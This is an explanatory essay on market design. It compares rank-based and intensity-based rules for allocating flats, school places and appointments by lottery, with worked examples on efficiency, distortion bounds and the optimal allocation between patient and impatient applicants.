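# Rankings and preference intensities in allocating indivisible goods without money

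## What is the difference between a ranking and an intensity?

Public bodies allocate many valuable goods without selling them, including flats, teaching posts, school places and clinic appointments. These goods are indivisible, meaning that each goes whole to one person, and each person needs only one. More people want the best ones than can have them, so the body needs a rule, which is a procedure that turns people's reports about what they want into an assignment. Economists have studied such rules since the 1970s. Most rules in use ask people only to rank the options. People with the same ranking can still differ in how much the gap between one option and the next matters to them, and a rule that uses only rankings treats them alike.

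Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv (2021), in *Who Cares More?*, discuss public housing, medical appointments and schools. Future tenants usually prefer a flat that becomes free sooner, patients prefer an earlier appointment, and parents prefer schools whose pupils do well in standardised tests. People in these settings largely agree on the order of the options, but they differ in how urgent their need is or in how much they would mind a somewhat worse school. *Filling Positions Without Transfers* (2026) gives a similar example of volunteers who agree on which placements are the most desirable but do not all care equally about getting one.

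In an ordinary market, prices would reflect these differences, because a person who cares more can offer more. For many of these goods, law or ethical norms rule out prices. Budish, Che and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, point to moral objections to treating some goods as commodities, and to the tendency of prices to favour the wealthiest people over the most deserving. An office could decide who gets what, but any fixed decision puts somebody last, and that person will probably think it unfair. Lotteries are therefore common, because they treat people alike before the draw, even though people end up with unequal goods after it.

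### How lotteries measure intensity

An ordinal preference, or ranking, is only the order in which a person likes the options. Suppose Nora likes flat A best, then B, then C. We can number the flats 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1, because only the order of the numbers matters. Arithmetic on such numbers is therefore meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two pairs of options. The first pair has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and the second has 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of all four options unchanged but increases the second pair's average to 5, so the second pair now has the higher average even though nobody's preferences have changed.

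A cardinal preference, or intensity, includes the size of the gaps between options. The standard way to measure it uses choices between lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Suppose Nora can choose between flat B for certain and a ticket that gives her A with some probability and C otherwise. If the chance of A is close to 100%, she takes the ticket, and if it is close to zero, she takes B. At some probability in between, say 40%, she is indifferent. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, the ticket is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. B is therefore also worth 0.4 to her, which places it 40% of the way up from C to A.

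Omar has the same ranking as Nora, but he will not give up B for less than an 80% chance of A. His utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0. Omar mostly wants to avoid C, while Nora mostly wants to get A, and their rankings do not show this difference.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers like these exist for anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions. She must be able to compare any two lotteries, and her preferences must not form a cycle. If she strictly prefers one lottery to another, she must still do so after small enough changes in the probabilities. She must also keep her preference when both lotteries are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. She then always prefers the lottery with the higher expected von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

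The method works for waiting times too. Ortoleva and colleagues consider people whose utility from a flat or an appointment falls at a constant rate with delay, so that something available in *x* years is worth e^(−*rx*), where a high *r* means impatience. Suppose one flat is free today, one in a year and one in five years. All tenants prefer an earlier flat, but impatient tenants are more willing to gamble for one. A tenant with *r* = 1 would give up the flat in a year for a gamble between today's flat and the five-year one if the chance of getting today's flat were above about 36%. A tenant with *r* = 0.1 would want a chance of at least about 76%.

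This measure cannot separate strength of preference from attitude to risk. A person may insist on an 80% chance because she finds B nearly as good as A or because she dislikes gambling, and her choices between lotteries don't show which. Ortoleva and colleagues note that their model can be interpreted as describing either sensitivity to quality or attitudes to risk. The ambiguity is harmless when predicting which lottery someone will pick, but it matters more when an official uses the numbers to measure how well off people are.

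### Relative and absolute value

Nora's utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 for A, B and C depend on our choice to set A at 1 and C at 0. If we instead set A at 60 and C at 10, B must be 30, which is still 40% of the way from C to A, and the predicted choices are the same. The zero point and the scale are conventions, so we can multiply all of a person's utilities by any positive number and add any constant to them without changing the predicted choices.

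The numbers alone therefore do not let us compare the strength of two people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers who rank three destinations in the same way and are indifferent at the same odds. One may love the top destination, while the other may merely find it the least bad. Likewise, flat A has utility 1 for both Nora and Omar because we chose to scale the numbers that way, which is no evidence that they need it equally.

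Tokarski (2026), in *Targeting Without Transfers*, distinguishes between absolute and relative values. A person's absolute values measure how much she needs the goods, with getting nothing valued at zero. Her relative values are her absolute values divided by their sum, and they measure how strongly she prefers one good to another. Suppose a family facing eviction has absolute values of 100 for flat A and 50 for flat B, and a comfortable family has values of 10 and 5. Both families have relative values of two thirds and one third. A lottery that gives A with probability *p*, B with probability *q* and nothing otherwise is worth 100*p* + 50*q* to the first family and 10*p* + 5*q* to the second. The first amount is always ten times the second, so the two families rank all such lotteries the same way.

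So no menu of lotteries can separate them. If the office designs a generous option for families in need and a modest one for everybody else, both families want the generous one. Economists call a rule incentive compatible when no type of person prefers the lottery meant for another type to her own. Tokarski concludes that no such rule can meaningfully elicit absolute values from people whose relative values are the same. Choices among the goods on offer reveal only relative value. Payments from outside the scheme could in principle reveal more, since a family in greater need might give up more of other things to get a flat, though it may also have the least to give up. The gap is substantial in practice. Tokarski notes that affordable housing programmes in many European countries serve both families facing eviction and middle-class households with steady jobs.

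### Random assignments

A random assignment is a table with a row for each person and a column for each good, where each entry is the probability that the person gets that good. Each row adds up to 1 if everyone gets something, and each column adds up to 1 if every good goes to someone. The office cannot draw for each person separately, because two people might then draw flat A. It has to draw once from a list of complete assignments in which everyone has a different flat.

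A suitable list always exists, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, and one can be built in rounds. Each round takes any complete assignment that uses only remaining entries above zero, gives it a probability equal to the smallest of those entries, and subtracts that amount from each of them. Every round reduces at least one entry to zero, so the procedure ends. Budish and colleagues extended the theorem to schools with many seats and to some kinds of quota.

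The same table of probabilities can usually be produced by more than one lottery over assignments. In *Decomposition Envy-Freeness in Random Assignment*, Kawase, Suksompong and colleagues (2026) consider three people who rank three goods the same way and each have a one-third chance of getting each good. One lottery chooses with equal probability among all six possible assignments. Another chooses with equal probability among only three, which are formed by seating the people in a circle and passing the goods round one place at a time. Under the six-assignment lottery, each person envies any given other person half the time. Under the three-assignment lottery, the second person envies the first two-thirds of the time. Each person's chance of getting each good is the same under both lotteries, and so is their expected utility, which is why most work deals with the table and ignores the choice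 of lottery.

### Efficiency before and after the draw

An assignment is ex post efficient if no reallocation of the goods people received would help someone and harm no one. This is a sensible minimum when tastes differ. If Nora has B and wants A, and Omar has A and wants B, they should swap. But when everyone has the same ranking, the requirement rules out almost nothing. If the best available goods are handed out, one to each person, then in any reshuffle the person who gives up the best good that changes hands gets something she likes less. Every such assignment is therefore ex post efficient, and the criterion gives no reason to choose one over another.

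Real rankings can be similar, though they are rarely identical. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009), in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*, examined applications to Boston's public schools for 2007–2008. At grade 9, only 8 of 26 schools had more first-choice applicants than seats, compared with about 22 if families' rankings had been unrelated to one another.

Similarly, a random assignment is ex ante efficient if no exchange of probabilities before the draw would raise someone's expected utility without lowering anyone else's. Suppose Nora, Omar and a third applicant, Pia, each start with a one-third chance of every flat. Nora's expected utility is (1 + 0.4 + 0) / 3, or about 0.47, and Omar's is 0.60. Omar then gives Nora a one-sixth chance of A and of C in exchange for her one-third chance of B. Pia's chances don't change.

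| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C | Expected utility before | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Omar | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Pia | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | unchanged | unchanged |

Nora and Omar both gain and nobody loses, so the equal lottery was not ex ante efficient. The office can produce the probabilities in the new table with one roll of a die. On a 1 or 2, Nora, Omar and Pia get A, B and C in that order. On a 3 they get A, C and B, on a 4 they get C, A and B, and on a 5 or 6 they get C, B and A. Each of these outcomes is ex post efficient, as was every outcome of the equal lottery. The improvement can be seen only before the draw, and only by someone who knows Nora's and Omar's intensities as well as their rankings. It does not depend on comparing Nora's intensities with Omar's, since each gains by his or her own measure.

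Ordinal efficiency is an intermediate criterion that needs only rankings. A table is ordinally efficient if no other table gives everyone at least as good a chance of her first choice, of one of her first two choices, and so on down the list, and gives someone a better chance at one of these levels. *Efficiency, Envy and Incentives* (2025) points out that ex ante efficiency in terms of utilities is stronger. When all applicants have the same ranking, ordinal efficiency rules out no more tables than ex post efficiency does. The chances of getting flat A add up to 1 across all applicants, so one applicant's chance can rise only if another's falls, and the same is true of the chances of getting A or B.

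### Two rules that use only rankings

The simplest rule in wide use is random priority, also known as random serial dictatorship. The office puts people in a random order, and each in turn takes her favorite of the remaining goods. People can choose in person or send in their rankings beforehand. Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, reports that Amsterdam assigns pupils to secondary schools this way.

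Many school systems use deferred acceptance instead, because they want some pupils to have priority at some schools, such as those with a sibling there or a home nearby. Each pupil applies first to the school at the top of her list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, as many as it has seats for, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to the next school on their lists, and each school compares the new applicants with those it has kept, sometimes dropping a pupil it held earlier. The places become final when there are no more rejections. Usually hundreds of pupils have the same priority, and a random draw breaks the ties. Che, Grenet and He (2025) explain in *Allocating Students to Schools* that deferred acceptance gives the same result as random priority if there are no priorities and every school uses the same draw.

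Both rules are strategy-proof, meaning that telling the truth is best for each person whatever the others report. Because the outcome is a lottery, Basteck defines this condition in terms of expected utility. Reporting her true ranking must give a person the highest expected utility she can get, whatever von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities lie behind that ranking. Random priority meets this condition because a person's report doesn't affect her place in the queue and only determines what she takes when her turn comes. Strategy-proofness alone does not make a rule good, since a pure lottery that ignores all reports is also strategy-proof, as Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues observe.

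If Nora, Omar and Pia report their common ranking and nobody has priority, either rule gives each of them a one-third chance of each flat. Nora and Omar could both gain by trading some of these chances. According to *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022), Lin Zhou first pointed out in 1990 that random priority is not ex ante efficient when people have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Pseudomarkets, in which people spend artificial money on probabilities, are meant to make such trades happen.

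### Adding up welfare

Ex ante efficiency rules out some tables but leaves many, including ones that heavily favour one person over another. To choose among them, economists often use utilitarian welfare, the sum of everyone's expected utility. Ortoleva and colleagues use a weighted version for a population with two types of people, W = αμ₁V₁ + (1 − α)μ₂V₂. Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the numbers of people of each type, V₁ and V₂ are their expected utilities, and α is the planner's weight on the first type. When α is one half, everyone counts equally.

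A sum of this kind requires a common scale, which choices between lotteries do not provide. Suppose Pia gets flat C and the office must assign A and B. If Nora's and Omar's utilities both run from 0 to 1, giving A to Nora and B to Omar yields 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, while the reverse yields 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so Nora should get A. Now suppose that housing matters ten times as much to Omar, so that his utilities for A, B and C are 10, 8 and 0. Giving A to Nora then yields 1 + 8 = 9, while giving it to Omar yields 10 + 0.4 = 10.4. Omar should now get A, although he would make the same choices between lotteries as before.

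People disagree about whether a common scale can be justified. Tokarski allows the values in his model to be read either as what people would be willing to pay if payment were possible, or as the planner's judgement of the social value of giving a good to one person rather than another. On the second reading, an office that gives extra weight to vulnerable households has set the scale itself, as a matter of policy.

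## What is lost when only rankings are used?

Ignoring intensities can leave everyone worse off, and this can be shown without measuring different people's preferences on a common scale. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues give an example with three students and three schools, where each school has one seat and no priorities among students. All three students rank the schools in the same order, but student 3 finds the second school more acceptable than the other two students do.

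| | School 1 | School 2 | School 3 | Expected utility, equal lottery | Expected utility, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Student 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Student 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.4 |

Deferred acceptance and random priority both give each student a one-third chance of each school. Each student's utilities add up to 1, so her expected utility is 1/3. The alternative sends student 3 to school 2 and tosses a coin to decide which of students 1 and 2 goes to school 1 and which goes to school 3. School 1 is worth 0.8 to each of them and school 3 is worth 0, so each expects 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. Student 3 also gets 0.4, so every student's expected utility rises by a fifth, measured by her own utilities.

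The gain is possible because the students value school 2 differently relative to the other two schools. On a scale where school 3 has value 0 and school 1 has value 1, school 2 has value 2/3 for student 3 and 1/4 for the others. In general, suppose school 2 has value *u* for one student and a larger value *w* for another, and pick any number *t* between *u* and *w*. The second student takes a small probability ε of school 2 from the first, and gives her *t*ε of school 1 and (1 − *t*)ε of school 3 in return. The second student gains ε(*w* − *t*) and the first gains ε(*t* − *u*), which are both positive. So when students with the same ranking all hold equal chances, any difference in intensity allows a trade that helps two of them.

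An ordinal rule can't make this trade reliably, because the three rankings are the same whichever student has the unusual intensities. Suppose the office always sent student 3 to school 2. If student 1 were the one with utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the three students' expected utilities would be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 0.9, compared with 1 under the equal lottery. The Boston mechanism, which fills each school first with students who rank it first, gives each student 0.4 in equilibrium, as does a pseudomarket with suitable prices.

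### Probabilistic serial

Some ordinal rules are better than others. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proposed one that avoids a kind of waste found in random priority. Manea (2009) reports that they found this waste in a four-person example, where another random assignment was better for all four.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben rank four flats in the order A, B, C, D, while Cal and Dee rank them B, A, D, C. Under random priority, Ann and Ben each have a 5/12 chance of A, 1/12 of B, 5/12 of C and 1/12 of D. Ann gets B only when Ben picks first and takes A, and she picks second. Cal and Dee likewise each have a 1/12 chance of A and a 1/12 chance of C. If Ann and Ben trade their chances of B for Cal and Dee's chances of A, and their chances of D for Cal and Dee's chances of C, then Ann and Ben each have a half chance of A and a half chance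 of C, and Cal and Dee each have a half chance of B and a half chance of D. All four are better off, however strong or weak their preferences are.

As with Nora and Omar's trade, the waste shows up only in the probabilities, but here we can find it from rankings alone. This is useful because people's preferences over lotteries are often difficult to learn, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez observe in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*.

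Bogomolnaia and Moulin's rule is called probabilistic serial, and Aziz and Brandl (2022) picture it as people eating the goods over time. Everyone starts eating her favourite good at time 0, at a speed of one good per unit of time. When a good has been fully eaten, each person who was eating it moves to her favourite remaining good. At time 1 each person has eaten one unit in total, and the share she ate of each good becomes her probability of getting it. In the example, Ann and Ben eat A while Cal and Dee eat B, and both flats run out at time 1/2. Ann and Ben then share C, and Cal and Dee share D, which produces the better table.

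Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that this rule always gives an ordinally efficient table. Their proof uses the order in which goods run out. If a table is not ordinally efficient, some people can trade shares in a circle so that each gives up part of one good for an equal part of a good she prefers. Suppose Ann gives up some of C for some of A. She started eating C only after A had run out, so A ran out before C. Similarly, the person who gives up A receives a good that ran out before A, and so on round the circle. Eventually someone receives C, which would then have run out before itself. This is impossible, so no such circle exists. However, the rule is not strategy-proof.

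For the three students with the same ranking, probabilistic serial changes nothing. All three eat school 1 until time 1/3, then school 2 until time 2/3, then school 3 until time 1, so each has a one-third chance of every school and an expected utility of 1/3. The swap between Ann's pair and Cal's pair worked because the pairs ranked the flats differently, but these students all rank the schools the same way.

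Fisher (2018), in *Efficient Random Assignment with Cardinal and Ordinal Preferences*, shows that no rule that disregards intensities always achieves the highest total utility, even if everyone reports truthfully. Classic pseudomarkets use intensities, but they don't always achieve it either.

### How large the loss can be

In the three-student example, the equal lottery yields a total utility of 1, while the best assignment yields 1.2. Computer scientists study the ratio of the best possible total to the total a rule yields, and call its worst-case value the rule's distortion. Calculating it requires adding up different people's utilities, so those utilities must be on a common scale.

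An ordinal rule can do extremely badly when nothing limits how much people's values can differ. In *A Few Queries Go a Long Way*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020) consider two people who both like the same good best. A rule that uses no lottery may give it to one of them when the other values it a million times more, so the rule can't guarantee any fixed share of the highest possible total value. Random priority, which does use a lottery, gives each of *n* people at least a 1/*n* chance of her favourite. Its expected total value is therefore at least 1/*n* of the highest possible, though this is a weak guarantee when *n* is large.

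Researchers therefore usually normalise the utilities, either by setting each person's best good at 1 and her worst at 0 or by making each person's utilities add up to 1. Both methods assume away differences in absolute need and leave only differences in relative value. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014) proved the main result, which holds for both methods, in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*. For every ordinal rule, there are some utilities for which it achieves at most a constant multiple of 1/√*n* of the best welfare. Random priority always achieves at least that order, so no ordinal rule improves on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

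A simplified version of their example for the first scale has 100 people who all rank 100 flats the same way. Ninety of them value the best flat at 1 and the rest at almost 0. Of the other ten, the first wants only the best flat, the second is almost equally happy with either of the best two, the third with any of the best three, and so on up to the tenth. The best assignment gives these ten people the ten best flats in order, for a total value of about 10.

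An ordinal rule that treats people alike must give all 100 of them the same chance of each flat, because their rankings are identical. The ninety people contribute 90 × 1/100 = 0.9 to expected welfare, and the other ten contribute (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 100 = 0.55. The total is 1.45, about a seventh of what is possible. Favouring particular people by name would not help in the worst case, since the ten could be anybody. With *n* people, the best total is about √*n*, or about 100 for 10,000 people, while the lottery's total stays just below 1.5.

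Random priority never falls below this order. For an ordinal rule on the first scale, it is enough to consider utilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose the best assignment gives *k* people goods worth nearly 1 to them. The first person to pick gets her favourite, so random priority always achieves at least 1, which is at least about 1/√*n* of the best total if *k* is at most √*n*. If *k* is larger, consider those of the *k* people who are still waiting and whose good is still free. Each pick removes at most two people from this group, so at least *k* − 2*l* remain after *l* picks. The next person to pick is one of them with probability at least (*k* − 2*l*)/*n*, and she then gets a good worth nearly 1. Summing over the first *k*/2 picks gives a total of roughly *k*²/(4*n*). This is *k*/(4*n*) of the best total *k*, or at least about 1/(4√*n*).

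Despite the shared result, the choice of scale matters. When everyone has the same ranking, making each person's utilities add up to 1 allows a much smaller loss than the first scale does. The equal lottery is then worth exactly 1/*n* to each person, for a total of 1. Nobody can value the good in *j*th place at more than 1/*j*, because her *j* best goods are each worth at least as much as that one and together are worth at most 1. The best total is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is about 5.2 for 100 people and 9.8 for 10,000.

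Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues get a loss of order √*n* on the second scale with an example in which people partly disagree. With 100 people, there are ten groups of ten and only ten desirable flats, and each group has a different favourite among them. One member of each group values the favourite at about 1 and everything else at almost nothing. The other nine value all ten desirable flats at about 1/10 each. Giving each favourite to the person who values it most yields a total of about 10. But the members of a group all report the same ranking, so an ordinal rule that treats them alike gives that person at most a one-tenth chance of her favourite, and the expected total is at most about 2.

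The worst case is much milder with few people. For three people on the first scale, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues calculate that random priority always achieves at least two thirds of the best possible welfare, and that no ordinal rule can guarantee more. They also describe a truthful rule that uses intensities and guarantees 69.9%, only slightly more.

Incentives are one reason the improvement is small. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that the 1/√*n* limit applies to every rule under which people have no reason to lie, including rules in which people report intensities. In *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2016) extend the limit to rules under which people misreport. They show that when each person's utilities add up to 1, every rule has cases where some equilibrium yields only about 1/√*n* of the best welfare. Probabilistic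 serial never does worse than that order in equilibrium. They conclude that a designer who wants the best worst-case guarantee needs only rankings. This conclusion applies only to the order of the guarantee, and a cardinal rule can still do better in particular cases, as the three-student example shows.

### How much a few numbers recover

Asking people to value every good would be a burden, especially if there are hundreds. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) shows that two numbers per person are enough to limit the loss to order √*n*, without lotteries or normalising utilities. The office collects rankings and asks each person how much her favourite is worth to her. It then imagines √*n* copies of each good, lets people choose in turn from this larger stock, and asks each person the value of what she chose. Finally, it treats every value it did not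 ask for as zero and picks the assignment with the highest total value.

This works because people fall into two groups. The first group's second question was about a good they like at least as much as the one they get in the best assignment. At most √*n* of them were asked about any one good, so giving each good to whichever of them values it most secures at least 1/√*n* of the group's total value in the best assignment. The second group's second question was about a good they like less than the one they get in the best assignment, which happens only if all √*n* copies of the better good had gone. The *n* people can use up the copies of at most √*n* goods, so this group has at most √*n* people. None of them loses more than the value of her favourite, which the office already knows. Together, these bounds mean that the best total is at most 1 + 2√*n* times the rule's total.

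Asking more questions helps further. *Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) shows that λ questions per person can keep the ratio of the best welfare to the rule's welfare below about λ*n*^(1/λ), for λ up to about log *n*. For 1,000 people, this bound is 63 with two questions, 30 with three and 19 with six. No rule that asks a fixed number of questions can improve on the order *n*^(1/λ). The earlier work by Amanatidis and colleagues shows that of order (log *n*)² questions per person are enough to keep the ratio below a constant, however many people take part. Their guarantees also hold when answers are rough, as long as each is within a constant factor of the truth. When people broadly agree on the ranking, the office can use a simpler rule that asks everyone about the same few positions.

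Yes-or-no questions are easier to answer but can be less informative. For example, an office might ask people which goods are worth at least some threshold to them. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching* (2024) shows that with *t* thresholds and no lottery, the worst-case loss is at least of order *n*^(1/*t*), which is √*n* for two thresholds.

All of these rules assume that people answer honestly, but nothing in the procedure stops someone who wants a flat from exaggerating how much it is worth to her. The rules without normalisation also need answers on a common scale, which people's choices among the goods cannot reveal. The results therefore measure how useful the missing information would be if an office could get it. That might be realistic when the office can check need itself, for example from medical records.

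### When little is lost

Worst-case results depend on carefully chosen utilities. Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and Homrighausen (2026), in *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms*, argue that such results are often too pessimistic, and study average performance when utilities are random. Their main assumption is that each good is equally likely to be a person's favourite. People may otherwise differ in any way, including in the strength of their preferences.

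When each person gets one good, their rule has people name only their favourites, and each named good goes to a random person among those who named it. With *n* people and *n* goods, the average share of goods that somebody names is 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which is always above 63%. Each of these goods goes to someone whose favourite it is, so each person has at least a 63% chance of getting her favourite. Expected welfare is therefore at least 63% of the best possible, however large *n* is. No rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more. The proof uses a case where people are usually indifferent between all the goods but on rare occasions someone values one good highly, and that person cannot be identified from rankings.

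Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, study what happens as the number of people grows. They keep the types of good fixed, such as a list of schools, and show that the probabilities under random priority and probabilistic serial converge as the number of copies of each type grows without limit. Random priority can be run by giving each person a random number between 0 and 1 and letting people pick in that order. A person whose number is 0.4 gets her best good among those left at "time" 0.4, which is the good she would be eating at that moment under probabilistic serial if goods ran out at the same times. The time at which a good runs out depends on luck when there are few copies, but luck averages out as copies are added, so the two rules converge. The 1/12 chances which Ann's pair and Cal's pair could have traded then shrink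 towards zero.

*Ordinal efficiency, fairness, and incentives in large markets* (Liu and Pycia, 2016) extends this to a much wider class of ordinal rules. It shows that all rules that meet four conditions lead to the same allocation in large markets. People with the same ranking must get the same lottery, and no small group may have much effect on what others get. As the market grows, the rule must also become ordinally efficient, and the gain from lying must disappear. An earlier version, *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives*, shows that picking at random among efficient rules that don't use lotteries becomes efficient as the market grows.

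These two results imply that the choice between sensible ordinal rules matters little in a large market, but the loss from using only rankings may remain. Suppose there are 1,000 students like each of the three in the example, and each school has 1,000 seats. Every ordinal rule that treats people alike gives each student a one-third chance of each school, because all the rankings are the same. Sending the 1,000 students like student 3 to school 2 and drawing lots among the rest still gives everybody an expected value of 0.4 instead of 1/3.

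The loss can disappear when people's tastes differ enough. Che and Tercieux (2018), in *Payoff equivalence of efficient mechanisms in large matching markets*, study a model in which a good's value to a person depends on a part common to everyone and an individual part that varies at random. For flats, the common part might be general quality and the individual part how well the flat suits a particular tenant. As the market grows, all ex post efficient rules, including having people pick in any fixed order, approach the same distribution of utilities and the highest possible total welfare.

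To see why, suppose all flats have equal quality, and each flat's fit for each person is a random number between 0 and 1. If people pick in turn, someone choosing from *m* remaining flats can expect a best fit of *m*/(*m* + 1). With 1,000 people and 1,000 flats, the average fit is about 0.994, so even perfect knowledge of intensities could add almost nothing. With only three people and three flats, it is about 0.64. In a large market, knowing intensities can still add little when flats differ in quality, because there are many flats of similar quality and most people can find one among them that suits them well.

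Che and Tercieux's model allows a good deal of agreement about which goods are better, but it also requires that people have individual tastes and care equally about the common part. If some people care more about the common part than others, total welfare depends on who gets the best goods, even if everyone's individual fit is perfect. Appointments that differ only in their date meet neither condition, since every patient prefers the earlier one and some patients mind the delay much more than others.

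## What is the best rule when everyone wants the same things?

When goods differ only in date, or in a quality everyone judges alike, the only useful thing applicants can tell an office is how much they care. Ortoleva and colleagues work out the best rule for such cases, first for an office that can see how urgent each person's need is and then for one that can't. Their paper dates from August 2021, and *Filling Positions Without Transfers* still cited it as a working paper in February 2026.

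In their model a single number *x* describes each good, and everybody prefers a lower *x*. It can be the date when a flat becomes free or a school's place in a league table. There are enough goods for everyone, each person needs one, and getting nothing is worth 0 and is worse than getting any good. People come in two types. Type P is patient, or prudent, and type I is impatient, or imprudent. Their utilities u_P and u_I both fall as *x* rises, but they curve differently, so that at every *x*

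u_P″(*x*) / u_P′(*x*) > u_I″(*x*) / u_I′(*x*).

This condition means that whenever P is indifferent between a good and a gamble that gives either a better or a worse one, I strictly prefers the gamble. With utility e^(−*rx*) the ratio is −*r*, so the condition holds whenever I discounts the future at a higher rate than P. The condition can also fit school choice, if some parents (type I) see large differences among the best schools and regard the rest as much the same, while others (type P) care equally about each step down the ranking.

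The paper's example has equal numbers of both types and a supply of one and a half times the population, spread evenly over the dates from 0 to 5. We can picture this as 500 patient and 500 impatient tenants, with 300 flats becoming free each year for five years. If the office fills flats as they become free, the last tenant moves in after three years and four months. With so many tenants, giving a type a lottery over dates amounts to spreading its members over those dates in fixed proportions.

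### When the office knows who is impatient

Some offices can observe urgency. A hospital can assess how ill someone is, and a housing department may know a family's circumstances. Such an office can choose the first-best, the allocation that maximises weighted welfare, with weight α on each patient tenant and 1 − α on each impatient one. It will use the first 1,000 flats, since otherwise it could move someone from a later flat to an empty earlier one. It only has to decide which 500 of these flats go to patient tenants.

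Imagine that all 1,000 flats were set aside for impatient tenants. Switching the flat at date *x* to a patient tenant would then change weighted welfare by

g(*x*) = αu_P(*x*) − (1 − α)u_I(*x*).

The office should therefore give patient tenants the 500 flats where g is highest, and impatient tenants the rest.

The function g has a single peak, or else rises or falls throughout. Its slope is αu_P′(*x*) − (1 − α)u_I′(*x*), and both derivatives are negative, so g rises when the ratio u_P′/u_I′ is below (1 − α)/α and falls when it is above. The curvature condition makes this ratio increase with *x*, so g can turn only once, from rising to falling. The flats with the highest g therefore form one unbroken stretch of dates. This stretch can lie at the end of the 1,000 flats, at the beginning or in the middle, which gives three possible structures.

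Impatient tenants go first when g is still high at the last date in use. Ortoleva and colleagues call this structure IP. Suppose the two types count equally and have discount rates of 0.1 and 1 a year. Then g is 0.33 when the 500th flat becomes free, at one year and eight months, and 0.34 when the 1,000th does, at three years and four months. It is lower at every date before the 500th flat becomes free. Patient tenants lose little by waiting, so they take the second 500 flats.

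Patient tenants go first (the PI structure) when g is highest at the start. This never happens in the discounting example with equal weights, because a flat today is worth 1 to both types, so g starts at zero and is positive afterwards. It can happen when patient tenants carry more weight. For example, with α = 2/3 and discount rates of 0.5 and 1, g falls from the first day.

In the remaining structure, IPI, patient tenants get the middle dates and impatient tenants get the earliest and latest ones. Discount rates of 0.5 and 1 with equal weights produce this structure. In that case, g peaks at about 1.39 years, and patient tenants get the flats from 0.72 to 2.39 years, two dates at which g has the same value. About 217 impatient tenants get a flat within the first nine months, and the other 283 wait at least 2.39 years.

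The best rule makes some of the most impatient people wait the longest, even though the office knows who they are, because there aren't enough early flats for all of them and waiting does most of its harm at the start. A delay from today to next year lowers the value of a flat by 0.63 for an impatient tenant and 0.39 for a patient one. A delay from year two to year three lowers it by only 0.09 for the impatient tenant and 0.14 for the patient one. Once an impatient tenant has missed the early flats, it is therefore better to make her wait even longer than to delay a patient tenant.

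The lottery in this structure comes from scarcity, so it becomes more likely as the impatient group grows. If there are few impatient tenants, the office can house them all early. As they replace patient tenants in a population of fixed size, the structure changes from IP to IPI at some point, provided that g peaks somewhere in the middle and is higher at the last date in use than at the first. When the patient type's discount rate is very low, patient tenants lose little by going last, but as it rises, long delays begin to hurt them and they move to the middle.

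### When tenants can hide their type

An office often cannot check how much a delay matters to someone. It can then only offer a menu of lotteries and let people choose. The menu must therefore be incentive compatible, meaning that no one prefers a lottery intended for someone else. The second-best allocation is the one with the highest welfare among those that meet this condition.

If one type gets all the early flats, the condition fails, because every flat in that type's lottery comes earlier than every flat in the other, and anyone would choose the early lottery whatever her discount rate. The IP and PI structures therefore cannot meet the condition when types are private. Under IPI, however, neither lottery is better at every date, so impatient tenants may prefer the gamble between early and late flats, and patient tenants may prefer the safer middle dates.

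Suppose patient tenants have a discount rate of 0.6, impatient tenants have a rate of 1.2, and the two groups have equal weights. The first-best allocation gives patient tenants a lottery over the flats with waits of 0.52 to 2.19 years, and impatient tenants get a lottery over the rest. Patient tenants value their own lottery at 0.46 and the other at 0.40, while impatient tenants value their own at 0.26 and the other at 0.23. Since each group prefers its own lottery, the office can achieve the first-best without knowing which tenants are patient.

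Ortoleva and colleagues prove that, for any utilities and supply that fit their model, the first-best is incentive compatible for a range of weights α. Moving the patient tenants' block of dates from early to late shows why. When the block is early, impatient tenants prefer it to the leftover dates. As the block moves later, the leftovers improve until impatient tenants are indifferent. At that point patient tenants still strictly prefer the block, because they are less willing to gamble, and they become indifferent only when it is later still. Between these two positions, neither type wants the other's allocation, and each position is the first-best for some weight.

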